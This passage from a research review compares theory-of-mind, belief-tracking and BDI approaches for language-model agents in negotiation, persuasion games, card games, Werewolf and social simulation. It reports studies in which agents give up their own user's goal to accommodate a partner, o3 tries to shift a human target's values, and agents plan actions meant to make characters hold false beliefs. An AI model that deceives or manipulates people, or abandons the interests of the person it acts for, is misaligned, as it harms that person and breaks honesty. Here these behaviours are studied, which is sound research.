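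None of the comparison agents wrote an equal amount of general reasoning before speaking. Comparison with the agent trained only on messages shows that mental states add something beyond practice at the task, but that agent writes nothing before it speaks. The extra text averaged only about 47 tokens for the fully trained agent, so length alone is unlikely to explain the gain, and stopping to plan is a more plausible explanation. When Qwen2.5-7B was prompted to write mental states, 22% of them were about itself, including its own intentions, so the step is partly a belief-desire-intention prompt. A fairer comparison would be an agent told to write two sentences of strategy without mentioning its partner.

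The scores also depend on which model judges the conversation. Hwang and colleagues repeated the scoring on the hard set with three other judges, and agents that used mental states still scored higher on average across all four. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 4.73 for the plain agent, 5.53 with prompting and 6.00 with full training. Three people also checked the main judge's explanations for 25 conversations and found its reasoning about goals valid in 84% of them, but they did not score the conversations themselves. All the judges could be biased towards warm, constructive dialogue, and nobody compared their scores with a concrete outcome such as a price.

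### Who gets the benefit?

It is also hard to tell whether a method gives an agent an advantage when both agents use it. If two agents that consider each other's feelings both score higher, they may just be better at finding compromises. To learn whether the method would help a buyer's agent, researchers need to test what happens when only one side uses it.

Hwang and colleagues ran such pairings on the hard set, swapping the roles so that neither side had the easier goal. They report the agent's own score and the average for both sides, which together let readers calculate the partner's score. These are the figures when every agent is built on Qwen2.5-7B.

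| Pairing | Agent's goal score | Plain partner's goal score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Agent with prompted mental states | 4.35 | 6.19 |
| Fully trained agent | 4.34 | 6.48 |

Compared with two plain agents, prompting left the combined score almost unchanged but moved about 0.9 points from the agent to its partner. Training increased the combined score slightly, but the partner got all of the increase. The partner also scored higher in every other pairing that Hwang and colleagues tested, including one where it was a much smaller model.

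They interpret the results more favourably because they compare the trained agent with the prompted one instead of the plain one. In that comparison, the trained 7B agent met its own goal as well or better with partners of all four sizes, and the combined result for both sides was always better. Both interpretations are consistent with an agent that has learned to accommodate its partner. Training rewards the average of how well the two sides meet their goals, so the agent can be rewarded for a message that gives up some of its own goal to satisfy the partner.

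For example, in one sample dialogue, Sophia wants to sell the rights to her play for a fair price, and Miles has a limited budget. The plain agent playing Sophia asks for $50,000, receives an offer of $40,000 and proposes $45,000. The trained agent reasons that Miles values the play but is short of money, and suggests starting with a smaller run and some community performances. Miles may well prefer this, but it isn't a sale of the rights. A designer who wants an agent to bargain for its user would have to reward the user's outcome during training.

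### Learning what to believe about an opponent

*EpiAgent* (2026) describes an agent that does train on its own outcome. Its policy has two stages. The first writes a belief about the opponent's private information, and the second chooses an action in light of that belief:

π(a | h, x) = Σ_m b(m | h, x) × μ(a | h, x, m)

Here h is the history, x is the agent's private information, and m is a hypothesis about the opponent. The belief stage b gives the probability that the agent writes each hypothesis, and the planning stage μ gives the probability of each action after the agent has written a given hypothesis. The formula has the same form as the one for chain of thought, except that the intermediate text must be about the opponent.

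Training the second stage is straightforward, because the game supplies a reward. The first stage is harder to train, since a real opponent doesn't reveal afterwards what she was hiding. *EpiAgent* solves this by rewarding a hypothesis for how well it predicts what the opponent does next:

r = log p(o′ | h, a, x, m)

where o′ is the next observation, usually the opponent's reply. Suppose the laptop buyer offers $540 and the seller answers, "I could do $570." If that reply had a probability of 0.4 under the hypothesis "she is in a hurry" and 0.1 under "she is patient", the rewards are −0.92 and −2.30, so training makes the first hypothesis more likely in similar situations. (The actual calculation also divides by the length of the reply.) The same language model supplies these probabilities, plays both sides during training, and switches between practising beliefs and practising actions every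 ten rounds of updates.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model from 2024, in two games. In the bargaining game, a buyer and a seller negotiate for up to ten turns over an item from a real classified ad. Each has a private target price, price limit and style (patient, balanced or urgent). An agent scores 1 for a deal at its target and 0 for a deal at its limit or no deal. A buyer with a target of $540 and a limit of $600 would score 0.5 for paying $570 and −0.5 for paying $630.

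These are the average scores against five kinds of opponent:

| Agent | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.142 | 0.202 |
| Hypothetical Minds | −0.203 | 0.235 |
| ReAct with reinforcement learning | 0.041 | 0.248 |
| EpiAgent without belief training | – | 0.204 |
| EpiAgent | 0.092 | 0.321 |

The agent in the fourth row, the ablation, writes a belief before every action and trains on the game's reward, but gets no reward for accurate predictions. It scored lower than the trained ReAct agent, which has no belief stage. Adding the prediction reward raised its score from 0.204 to 0.321. Both versions write a belief, so extra text can't explain the difference, and the comparison is better controlled than the one on Sotopia. It suggests that a separate belief stage helps little until the agent learns to write accurate beliefs.

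The untrained buyers averaged below 0 because they sometimes paid more than their own limit. They made no invalid moves as buyers, and walking away scores 0, so only overpaying could have made the average negative. A hard-coded block on offers above the limit would have helped them more than most reasoning about the seller. Overpaying could explain EpiAgent's lead over the trained ReAct agent only if that agent also kept overpaying.

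### Swapping the belief

An agent might write a sensible belief and then fail to act on it, as many models did on the story tests. *EpiAgent* checks for this directly by replacing the opponent's style in the fully trained agent's belief with either a random style or the true one, then letting the agent act as usual against a ReAct opponent.

| Belief supplied | Bargaining, buyer | Bargaining, seller | Poker, second player | Poker, first player |
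|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.009 | 0.406 | 0.049 | 0.091 |
| The agent's own | 0.160 | 0.429 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| True | 0.197 | 0.506 | 0.232 | 0.195 |

The agent and the game are the same in every row, so the stated belief must influence the action. As the buyer, the agent did better with true beliefs than with random ones, and its own beliefs gave 80% of that improvement. As the seller, its own beliefs gave only 23%, and the gain of 0.023 over random beliefs is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. A buyer facing an urgent seller can hold out for a much lower price, while the seller in this game did well regardless of its beliefs.

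A random style is wrong most of the time and stays fixed for the whole game, so the first row shows how much acting on a bad belief hurts the agent's results. It doesn't show how the agent would do with no belief. The agent also had an easier task than a real buyer, because its prompt describes how each of the three possible styles behaves, and the true one is always among them.

The second game was Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player gets one card and can bet on it or bluff. After five rounds, the player with more chips scores 1 and the other scores −1. A player who makes an illegal move ends the game and loses 3 points. Training the belief stage also raised the first player's average score in this game, from 0.031 to 0.091.

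That result depends on how often training switches between beliefs and actions. As second player against a ReAct opponent, EpiAgent scored 0.181 when training switched every ten rounds, 0.041 when it switched every five, and 0.039 when it switched every fifteen. With the latter two schedules, it scored lower than the trained ReAct agent, which has no belief stage and scored 0.109 in the same position. The researchers used this comparison to choose their schedule.

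Hypothetical Minds, which relies on prompting alone, had mixed results in these games. It did worse than ReAct as a buyer and slightly better as a seller. In poker games without illegal moves, it averaged −0.015 as second player, compared with −0.189 for ReAct. But it made an illegal move in 55% of its games, against 23% for ReAct, and with the penalties included, its average was about twice as bad as ReAct's. A 3-billion-parameter model may have trouble following the rules when it also has to reason about an opponent.

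### Persuading a target whose mind is hidden

In bargaining, an agent can learn about the other side by watching its offers. An agent trying to persuade someone can also ask them questions. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) built a game called MindGames to test whether models would ask, in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*

The persuader wants a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine facts, but the target knows only five. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the target currently prefers C but values both fast development and safety. If the persuader reveals that A speeds up development and that C makes models less safe, the target will switch to A. But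 if the persuader also reveals the advantages of B, the target will choose B. The persuader can't lie, so success depends on revealing the right two facts and withholding others.

The target in the original version is a program that always picks the best option given its values and the facts it has. It accepts what it is told and answers questions about its values and knowledge, but doesn't volunteer either. The persuader sees this information from the start in the revealed condition, but has to ask for it in the hidden condition.

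A persuader that revealed facts at random would seldom win. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two are harmful and five make no difference. If the persuader draws n facts at random, with repeats allowed, its chance of winning is

P = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2 × (6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The bracketed expression is the chance of then drawing both necessary facts from the remaining seven. More draws make the first factor smaller and the second larger, and their product peaks at 7.5% when n is 6.

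OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, won 78% of games in the revealed condition, and people won 22%. In the hidden condition, people won 29% and o1-preview did no better than chance. It could work out which facts would sway a target with known values, but it seldom asked targets about their values. It typically disclosed two or three facts in its first message, while people usually began with questions.

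Moore and colleagues then tried several changes to the hidden condition, running 20 games for each. Adding a hint that the persuader might ask about preferences didn't help o1-preview win. Showing it one well-played game raised its success rate to 60%, and making it choose explicitly on each turn between asking and disclosing raised it to 80%. Models without reasoning training also asked more questions under these changes, but they didn't win more often, so they probably couldn't use the answers.

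On the story tests, models often failed to use what they had inferred, whereas o1-preview could use the information but didn't try to get it. A prompt telling the laptop agent to "consider the seller's situation" may help less than a harness that has it choose, before each message, whether to ask her a question or make an offer.

### Why success at persuasion isn't evidence of theory of mind

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with o3, a stronger reasoning model from 2025. They used three kinds of target: the same program, a person playing a role with assigned values, and a person acting on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

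| Target | o3, revealed | o3, hidden | People, revealed | People, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 65% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| Person with assigned values | 66% | 51% | 35% | 34% |
| Person with their own values | 94% | 43% | 54% | 37% |

Against the program, o3 had the same weakness as o1-preview. Its success rate in the hidden condition rose from 6% against the program to 51% with human targets, although it asked them only 0.4 questions per game on average. It disclosed an average of 4.4 facts per game. Its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only in the revealed condition.

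To find out why people were easier to persuade, Moore and colleagues worked out what the program would have chosen after each conversation with a person. In the hidden condition with assigned values, the facts disclosed would have persuaded the program in only 2% of games, whether the persuader was o3 or a human. Models and people therefore persuaded human targets almost entirely by means other than finding the two facts that would move a strictly rational target.

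Part of the explanation is goodwill. When two options looked equally good, the program kept its original choice, whereas a person could agree to the one the persuader wanted. People chose differently from the program in 39% of games. About half of these choices were equally good given what they had learned, and the other half were better by their assigned values, so people weren't simply being fooled. People also volunteered information that the program would have given only if asked.

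When people acted on their own values, a persuader could also try to change those values. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. This was an attempt to change what the target wanted from safety policy rather than to supply a missing fact.

A persuader can succeed in all these ways by giving everyone the same speech. A charity that sends the same moving letter to a million households will receive donations without modelling any of the recipients. Success is evidence of theory of mind only if it depends on the persuader adapting what it says to the particular target's beliefs or values. The game with the program requires such adaptation, but most studies of persuasive language models don't.

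Failure against the program is weaker evidence that a model lacks a theory of mind. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 represents minds by association, while people have a causal model of them, but they acknowledge that poor multi-step planning or an unusually unhelpful target could produce the same result. When it had to choose between asking and disclosing, o1-preview reached 80%, which favours the planning explanation. People, who do have a theory of mind, also succeeded in only 29% of their games against the program.

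The revealed condition gives the persuader the correct answer, so it provides a rough idea of how much a perfect theory-of-mind step could add. With the answer revealed, o3 did 59 percentage points better against the program. It did 15 points better with role-playing people, which could be chance, and 51 points better with people acting on their own values. That last comparison rests on 18 games in one condition and 23 in the other. The researchers had excluded more than half of the games in that experiment, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match their survey answers. When they relaxed this rule, the difference was no longer significant.

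### Second-order prompts in a card game

An agent that competes has a reason to think about what its opponents expect from it. In *Evaluating and Enhancing LLMs Agent Based on Theory of Mind in Guandan*, Yim, Chan and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this using Guandan, a Chinese card game in which two teams of two race to get rid of their cards. They gave models one of three prompts. With the basic prompt, the model had to make a plan. With the first-order prompt, it also had to infer the other players' habits and likely cards, and with the second-order prompt, it also had to infer what those players might believe about its own plans. A separate model trained on the game narrowed each choice to five good moves.

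GPT-4-turbo's average scores over 40 games against each opponent were as follows, where 4 is the best possible result and −4 the worst.

| Prompt | Random opponent | Rule-based opponent | Danzero+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3.78 | 2.98 | −2.97 | 1.26 |
| First-order | 4.00 | 3.32 | −3.14 | 1.39 |
| Second-order | 4.00 | 3.40 | −0.88 | 2.17 |

Almost all the benefit of the second-order prompt came from games against Danzero+, a strong program trained by reinforcement learning. This pattern is plausible, since second-order reasoning should matter most against a skilled opponent, but no other model improved nearly as much against Danzero+, and Yim and colleagues report no margins of error. Six of the seven models they tested had a higher average with the first-order prompt than with the basic one. The exception was Baichuan2-13B, which averaged 1.12 with the basic prompt, 0.85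 with the first-order prompt and 0.94 with the second-order prompt.

The random opponent serves as an unplanned control because it has no habits to infer. The first-order prompt still raised the scores of six of the seven models against it. The prompt may have helped them coordinate with their teammate or keep track of the cards, or the extra analysis may have been useful whatever its subject. The shortlist of moves also had a much larger effect than the prompts. It raised GPT-3.5's average by 2.8 points with the basic prompt, and switching to the first-order prompt then added 0.3.

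### A player who wants to look guilty

In Werewolf, villagers vote each day to exile somebody, while wolves pretend to be villagers and kill one of them each night. As in most hidden-role games, suspicion is a simple signal, and a villager can do well by voting for whoever seems most suspicious, without considering what anyone wants. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) undermines this strategy by adding a third side, the Jester, which wins only if the others vote to exile it. The Jester therefore tries to look guilty, and everyone else loses if it wins.

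Each game had six villagers, a doctor who sides with them, two wolves and a Jester, all played by the same model. Across 60 games with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, the Jester won 55%, the villagers 37% and the wolves 8%. When Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager in games with GPT-4.1, the villagers won all 11. The model could therefore find the wolves when no player was trying to look guilty.

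The most revealing result is that the wolves voted to exile the Jester on the first day in 60% to 70% of the main games with GPT-4.1, which made the wolves lose at once. The prompts had warned every player that somebody who looks suspicious may be the Jester. Mittal argues that the wolves couldn't tell who the Jester was, because another model that read the transcripts identified the Jester only 25% of the time, no better than guessing among four roles. But a wolf, unlike a villager, knows who the other wolf is. On average, players rated the wolves and the Jester as far more suspicious than anyone else, so a wolf that sees players suspect somebody other than its partner has good reason to think that player is the Jester. Drawing that conclusion takes one step of reasoning about why a player might want to look guilty.

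Mittal didn't test whether an explicit step would lead the wolves to it. The nearest thing in the experiment is a file of lessons that the Jester's model wrote after each game and read before the next. With the file, the Jester's success rate rose from 30% to 70% for DeepSeek and from 40% to 60% for Llama, but fell from 70% to 60% for GPT-4.1. Ten games per condition are too few to measure such effects reliably. In a larger run with GPT-4.1, in which players changed roles between games, the Jester's success rate rose from 63% to 93%.

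Mittal also sorted the lessons by order of theory of mind and linked the results to how much each model gained. Mittal calls a lesson third-order if it contrasts two impressions, such as seeming like a wolf without seeming like a villager, which is not the usual meaning of the term. DeepSeek wrote the most third-order lessons (15% of its total) and gained the most in the main games. But Llama wrote none and still gained more than GPT-4.1, which wrote a few. Many of DeepSeek's lessons were advice on how to imitate a wolf, which a Jester could follow without modelling any particular player.

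## Which approach suits which task?

Most of the experiments so far tested one approach at a time. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) came closer to a direct comparison by switching theory of mind and stored beliefs on and off separately in the same task.

### Three agents and four districts

Three agents keep a simulated city supplied, one with food, one with medicine and one with security. District 1, the depot, connects to districts 2 and 3, which both connect to district 4. Each agent gets up to seven turns, and on each turn it either moves to a neighbouring district or unloads supplies where it is.

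A district uses 10 units of a resource per turn. Its health starts at 100 and falls when stocks run low:

| Stock of a resource | Health lost that turn |
|---|---|
| 20 units or more | 0 |
| 10 to 19 units | 5 |
| Fewer than 10 units | 10 |

A district that starts with 30 units and receives nothing loses 0, 0, 5 and then 10 points of health on successive turns. An agent that waits for health to fall may reach district 4 too late, because it is two moves from the depot. The team's score is the average final health of the three districts other than the depot.

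In the base version, each agent writes a message to the others and chooses an action. With theory of mind, it also writes what it expects the others to do. With internal beliefs, it writes down its beliefs about the city, and the system translates them into formal logic and checks them for contradictions. If the system finds one, a language model explains the problem and the agent tries again, up to three times. A fourth version has both additions. The logic check can't catch a false belief, such as that district 4 has plenty of food, if it is consistent with the agent's other beliefs.

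Kostka and Chudziak show the scores in a chart and describe them as follows.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | High in all four versions, with little variation |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | High, and mostly indistinguishable from GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o mini | Intermediate, with some fluctuation |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Best with theory of mind alone, worse when internal beliefs were added to it |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Low in all four versions, but better with the additions |

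Kostka and Chudziak are not fully consistent about which models benefit from theory of mind. When they discuss the agents' messages, they write that stronger models sometimes coordinated better with it, while weaker ones often made false predictions. In their conclusions, they write that the weaker models are the ones that benefit. Both statements could be true if GPT-4o and Claude had little room to improve and the weaker models gained on average despite making more false predictions. However, the researchers ran no significance tests, and all five models date from 2024 or earlier.

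Theory of mind is also of little use in this task. Only one agent carries food, so no other agent can deliver it by mistake. Agents announce their plans in their messages, so teammates can read the plans instead of inferring them. An agent that can carry enough can supply districts 2, 4 and 3 in a single loop of six turns, which may be a good route whatever the others do. The internal-beliefs version adds both a written record and a logic check with retries, so the experiment can't show which of the two made a difference.

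### From labels to features

*Agent System*, the documentation for the social simulator YuLan-OneSim, describes all three approaches as interchangeable planners. It recommends chain of thought for immediate decisions, BDI for long-term goals, and theory of mind for negotiation and other social situations. It gives no evidence for this advice. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) evaluated the simulator's scenarios, reliability and speed in *YuLan-OneSim*, but did not compare the planners.

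In code, these planners can be simpler than their names suggest. Each is one prompt, sent to the model in a single call. The BDI prompt asks for intentions, but the planner has no rule for keeping or dropping them. The theory-of-mind prompt leaves out the agent's own profile and memory, which the other two include. If an agent negotiates differently after a user switches to the theory-of-mind planner, the missing memory could be the reason.

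The choice of approach should depend on the features of the task, though length matters less than people often assume. Agents in ordinary loops already finish software tasks that take a person a week. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) lists forgotten goals among the weaknesses of language-model agents, but the studies it cites for this are from 2023 and 2024. There is more reason to store a goal in code when the user may cancel it or a tempting alternative may appear halfway through the task. How often the agent should reconsider the goal depends on how fast the world changes and how much time and compute each check takes.

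Another party's private information is a reason to model that party only if knowing it could change the agent's choice, as a seller's lowest price could. A count of past moves may be enough to predict a party that never adapts. Old counts become misleading when the party adapts, and the agent may then need to consider what that party expects. But two agents that adapt to each other by the same rule can keep making the same mistake, as the Follow-the-Leader pairs did.

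When the other party has no reason to lie, asking is usually simpler than inferring. An agent that can't send messages can still influence what others believe through its actions. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), agents sent characters to different rooms so that what the characters saw would give them particular beliefs. Current models could plan such moves and succeeded more often when the intended belief was true than when they had to deceive. An agent could use the same ability to show a teammate where something is.

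The last feature is whether someone must be able to audit the decision. A chain of thought is easy to read, but an auditor needs an experiment, such as the belief swap in *EpiAgent*, to tell whether the stated reason affected the action. If ordinary code makes the decision from stored beliefs and rules, an auditor can trace it without an experiment, although a model may still have recorded a false belief.

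The table applies these features to eight tasks.

| Task | Important feature | Suitable approach | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a laptop and its shipping fit the budget | Every figure is in the prompt | Chain of thought | Experiments on planning puzzles that also state every fact |
| Fix a program over several hours | Tests reveal mistakes, and the agent can undo them | Chain of thought in a ReAct loop | Experiments, though none added BDI for comparison |
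| Buy a laptop within a week | The user may cancel, and payments are hard to reverse | Goal and commitment stored in code | Reasoning, with support from Tileworld on when to reconsider |
| Negotiate with a stranger | The seller hides her lowest price | Trained beliefs about the seller | Experiment with one small model (*EpiAgent*) |
| Persuade somebody whose values are unknown | They answer questions but volunteer nothing | An explicit choice between asking and telling | Experiment with o1-preview (MindGames) |
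| Divide two jobs without messages | The agents must choose differently | A fixed rule, or a coin toss after each clash | Reasoning. Experiments show that theory of mind can fail here |
| Search a building as a team | Each agent sees only part of it | A written record of what the team has found | Experiment with GPT-4, three trials per version |
| Approve refunds | An auditor will review the decisions | Beliefs and rules stored in code | Reasoning |

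Many real tasks combine the demands of several rows. *Agentic World Modeling* points out that a social agent has to model other minds while also keeping its own goals and memory consistent over a long interaction. An agent that bargains for a week needs both abilities, because it may understand the seller perfectly and still abandon its own goal by agreeing to pay $640.

### What each decision costs

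An agent makes one model call if it decides in one step, and at least two if it first predicts the other party's action and then responds in a separate call.

Higher orders cost more. Simulating an order-0 partner takes one call. An order-1 partner predicts the agent before acting, so simulating that partner takes two calls, and an order-2 partner takes three. The agent in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* considers all three because it doesn't know its partner's order. If every step is a separate call and the agent reuses nothing, one decision takes

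1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 7 calls

where the final call chooses the response. For partners of every order from 0 to K, the total is (K + 1)(K + 2)/2 + 1, so adding order 3 would bring it to 11.

Some of this work repeats. To simulate an order-2 partner, the agent has to predict an order-0 partner, which it has already done. Reusing that prediction reduces the total from seven calls to six. If the agent then decides that its partner is order 0, it has already worked out its response as well, as part of the order-2 simulation, so five calls are enough. (This assumes that both players see the same things.)

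A designer could also put every step into one prompt, as YuLan-OneSim does. This takes one call and produces a longer answer, but Hypothetical Minds did better when it split its reasoning about the opponent into separate calls.

The number of model calls also grows with the number of parties. If each of N agents predicts every teammate in a separate call and then chooses its own action in another, each agent makes N calls and the team makes N² per round. Ten agents therefore need 100 calls, compared with 10 without predictions. Simulating theory-of-mind orders 0 to 2 for every teammate, without reusing results, raises the total to 550.

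Most decisions don't need any of this. Suppose the laptop agent makes 40 decisions in a week, five of which are messages to the seller. Using seven calls for every decision would take 280 calls, but using seven for each message and one for each other decision would take 70. If the agent instead takes one first-order step before each message, the total is 45. For one purchase, the extra calls are probably worth it, since watching for a price cut was worth $3.70 in the earlier example. The delay they add may be a bigger problem, especially for an agent working beside somebody in a kitchen.

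Storing beliefs and intentions can take more or fewer model calls than plain reasoning, depending on whether a model or ordinary code checks them. In the city experiment, a turn that uses all three attempts takes at least five calls, three for the agent's replies and two for the explanations that follow the first two replies. But if ordinary code checks whether the seller has withdrawn or the deadline has passed, the agent can keep its commitment without calling the model.

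An agent can also save calls by using each plan for longer. Mesa-LLM's *Reasoning System* describes a strategy called ReWOO, for "reasoning without observation", in which a plan can remain valid for several steps. If each plan lasts three steps, the agent plans four times in 12 steps instead of 12 times, but it reacts later when something changes.

Training can also replace computation during use. Hwang and colleagues say that exploring several hypotheses about a partner during a conversation takes a lot of computation, and they trained their agent partly to avoid this. Such training makes more sense for an agent that will have thousands of similar conversations than for one that will buy a single laptop.

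### Simulating people

Researchers also use agents to simulate people, and these agents succeed when they behave as real people would. A simulated buyer should get the price that a real buyer would, even if real buyers are hasty or badly informed. An approach that helps a purchasing agent negotiate better prices may therefore make a simulation less accurate.

Failures of theory of mind can also make social simulations less realistic. Models often expected Mary to report mould she couldn't see, and a simulated town whose shoppers did the same would be a poor guide to a real one. *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models simulate social situations better when every agent has all the information than when some of it is private.

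BDI has long been used in social simulation, and Adam and Gaudou (2016), in *BDI agents in social simulations*, recommend it when the subject is individual human behaviour. Many older simulations treat people as particles that respond to forces, which can work well for a crowd leaving a building. In a BDI simulation of the aftermath of an earthquake, each resident can have a different and partly wrong map of the blocked roads. People also tend to explain their actions in terms of beliefs and goals, so farmers or pilots can help to build the model and understand its results, and the agent can give its reasons in the same terms.

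Adam and Gaudou think BDI is most useful for training, where trainees need realistic characters who can explain themselves, and less useful for discovering or proving general principles. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, agents follow a simple rule about how many similar neighbours they want, and even a mild preference can divide a city into separate areas. If the agents also had emotions and long-term plans, it would be harder to tell what caused the pattern.

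Detailed agents also need detailed data. A city's statistics may include the number of burglaries, but not what the burglars believed. A standard BDI engine also often takes the first plan that fits the situation, and Adam and Gaudou note that people don't usually decide this way. In 2016, computing also limited the number of agents, because BDI agents needed much more of it than simple ones. Language models have made this problem worse. A simulation of 100,000 agents over 100 steps takes 10 million calls if each decision takes one call, and 70 million if each takes seven. At $0.001 per call, a single run costs $10,000 or $70,000, and researchers normally want many runs with different settings to see which results are stable.

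Some evidence suggests that an explicit planning stage can make simulated people more lifelike. In *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design*, Yan, Piao and colleagues (2025) gave agents needs that change over time, such as hunger and a wish for company. When a need becomes active, the agent lists possible actions and scores each by how much the agent likes it, whether others would approve, and how feasible it is. The researchers compared the agents' social visits with location data from New York.

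| | Share of trips that were social | Median distance of social trips |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 15.4% | 5.02 km |
| Full agent | 12.3% | 3.44 km |
| Agent without planning | 23.3% | 8.06 km |

The full agent was closer on both measures, although it made too few social trips and kept them too short. Without planning, agents travelled to meet people when a real person would probably have sent a message. Like BDI, the design turns needs into a chosen course of action, but the experiment doesn't compare it with a BDI agent, or with one that reasons freely at the same length.

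Modellers who want to run such comparisons can use Mesa-LLM, which extends the agent-based simulation toolkit Mesa. It keeps Mesa's scheduling and environments unchanged and uses a language model to make agents' decisions. Its reasoning strategies are chain of thought, ReAct and ReWOO. It has no ready-made BDI or theory-of-mind planner, but a user could add one because the reasoning component is separate from the agent. Mesa-LLM was still under active development as of version 0.3.2 (April 2026).

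In Mesa-LLM, an agent's observation can include its neighbours' internal attributes as well as their positions. If fear is one of those attributes, the agent can read its neighbour's fear directly, which no real person can do. A modeller who wants agents to use theory of mind to infer each other's feelings has to exclude such attributes from their observations.

### Should a simulation model thought?

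A simulated population can give realistic answers for the wrong reasons. *Position: Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) argues that this matters most when researchers want to know how people would respond to a change. In its example of a simulated town meeting on flood insurance, rural residents, planners and low-income renters all come to support the same subsidy in the name of "equity" and "resilience", and nobody mentions displacement or taxes. Each speech might sound plausible, but the agreement could come from the model's preference for moderate answers.

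The proposed remedy is to interview real people about their reasons and turn their answers into a graph of causes and effects. In a worked example about surveillance cameras, one interviewee says that people worry less about privacy if they know how the data will be used. When the researchers set transparency to "high" in the graph, the probability of concern about privacy falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the probability of opposing the cameras from 0.7 to 0.2. Readers can trace the links to see why the simulated person changed their mind.

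One objection is that real people are inconsistent and often invent reasons after they have decided. The paper replies that a simulated person may hold contradictory views, but the model should represent how they came to hold them. This addresses inconsistency better than it addresses invented reasons. If interviewees make up their explanations afterwards, a graph of those explanations will describe how they justify their opinions, not how they form them. BDI has the same weakness because, as Adam and Gaudou write, it reflects "the way people think they think". The surveillance example only illustrates the method. Testing it would mean changing a real policy and seeing whether the graph predicts people's new opinions better than a plain prompt does.

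Taillandier and colleagues are more cautious about using language models in simulation. They think the models are well suited to games and training, where characters need to be believable, but much less suited to explaining or predicting what a society will do. Modellers can state and defend the rules they write, but the assumptions behind a language model's choices are hidden in its parameters. The models also tend towards an "average persona", which removes the differences between people that many social patterns depend on.

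They recommend hybrids, in which explicit rules run most of the simulation and a language model handles selected decisions. In an epidemic model, for example, the rules could determine how the disease spreads, while a language model decides how a resident responds to a public health message. One model could also answer for a whole group, with some variation added for each member. That would reduce the number of calls to the language model, but the modeller would have to decide, preferably using data on real people, how much the members differ.
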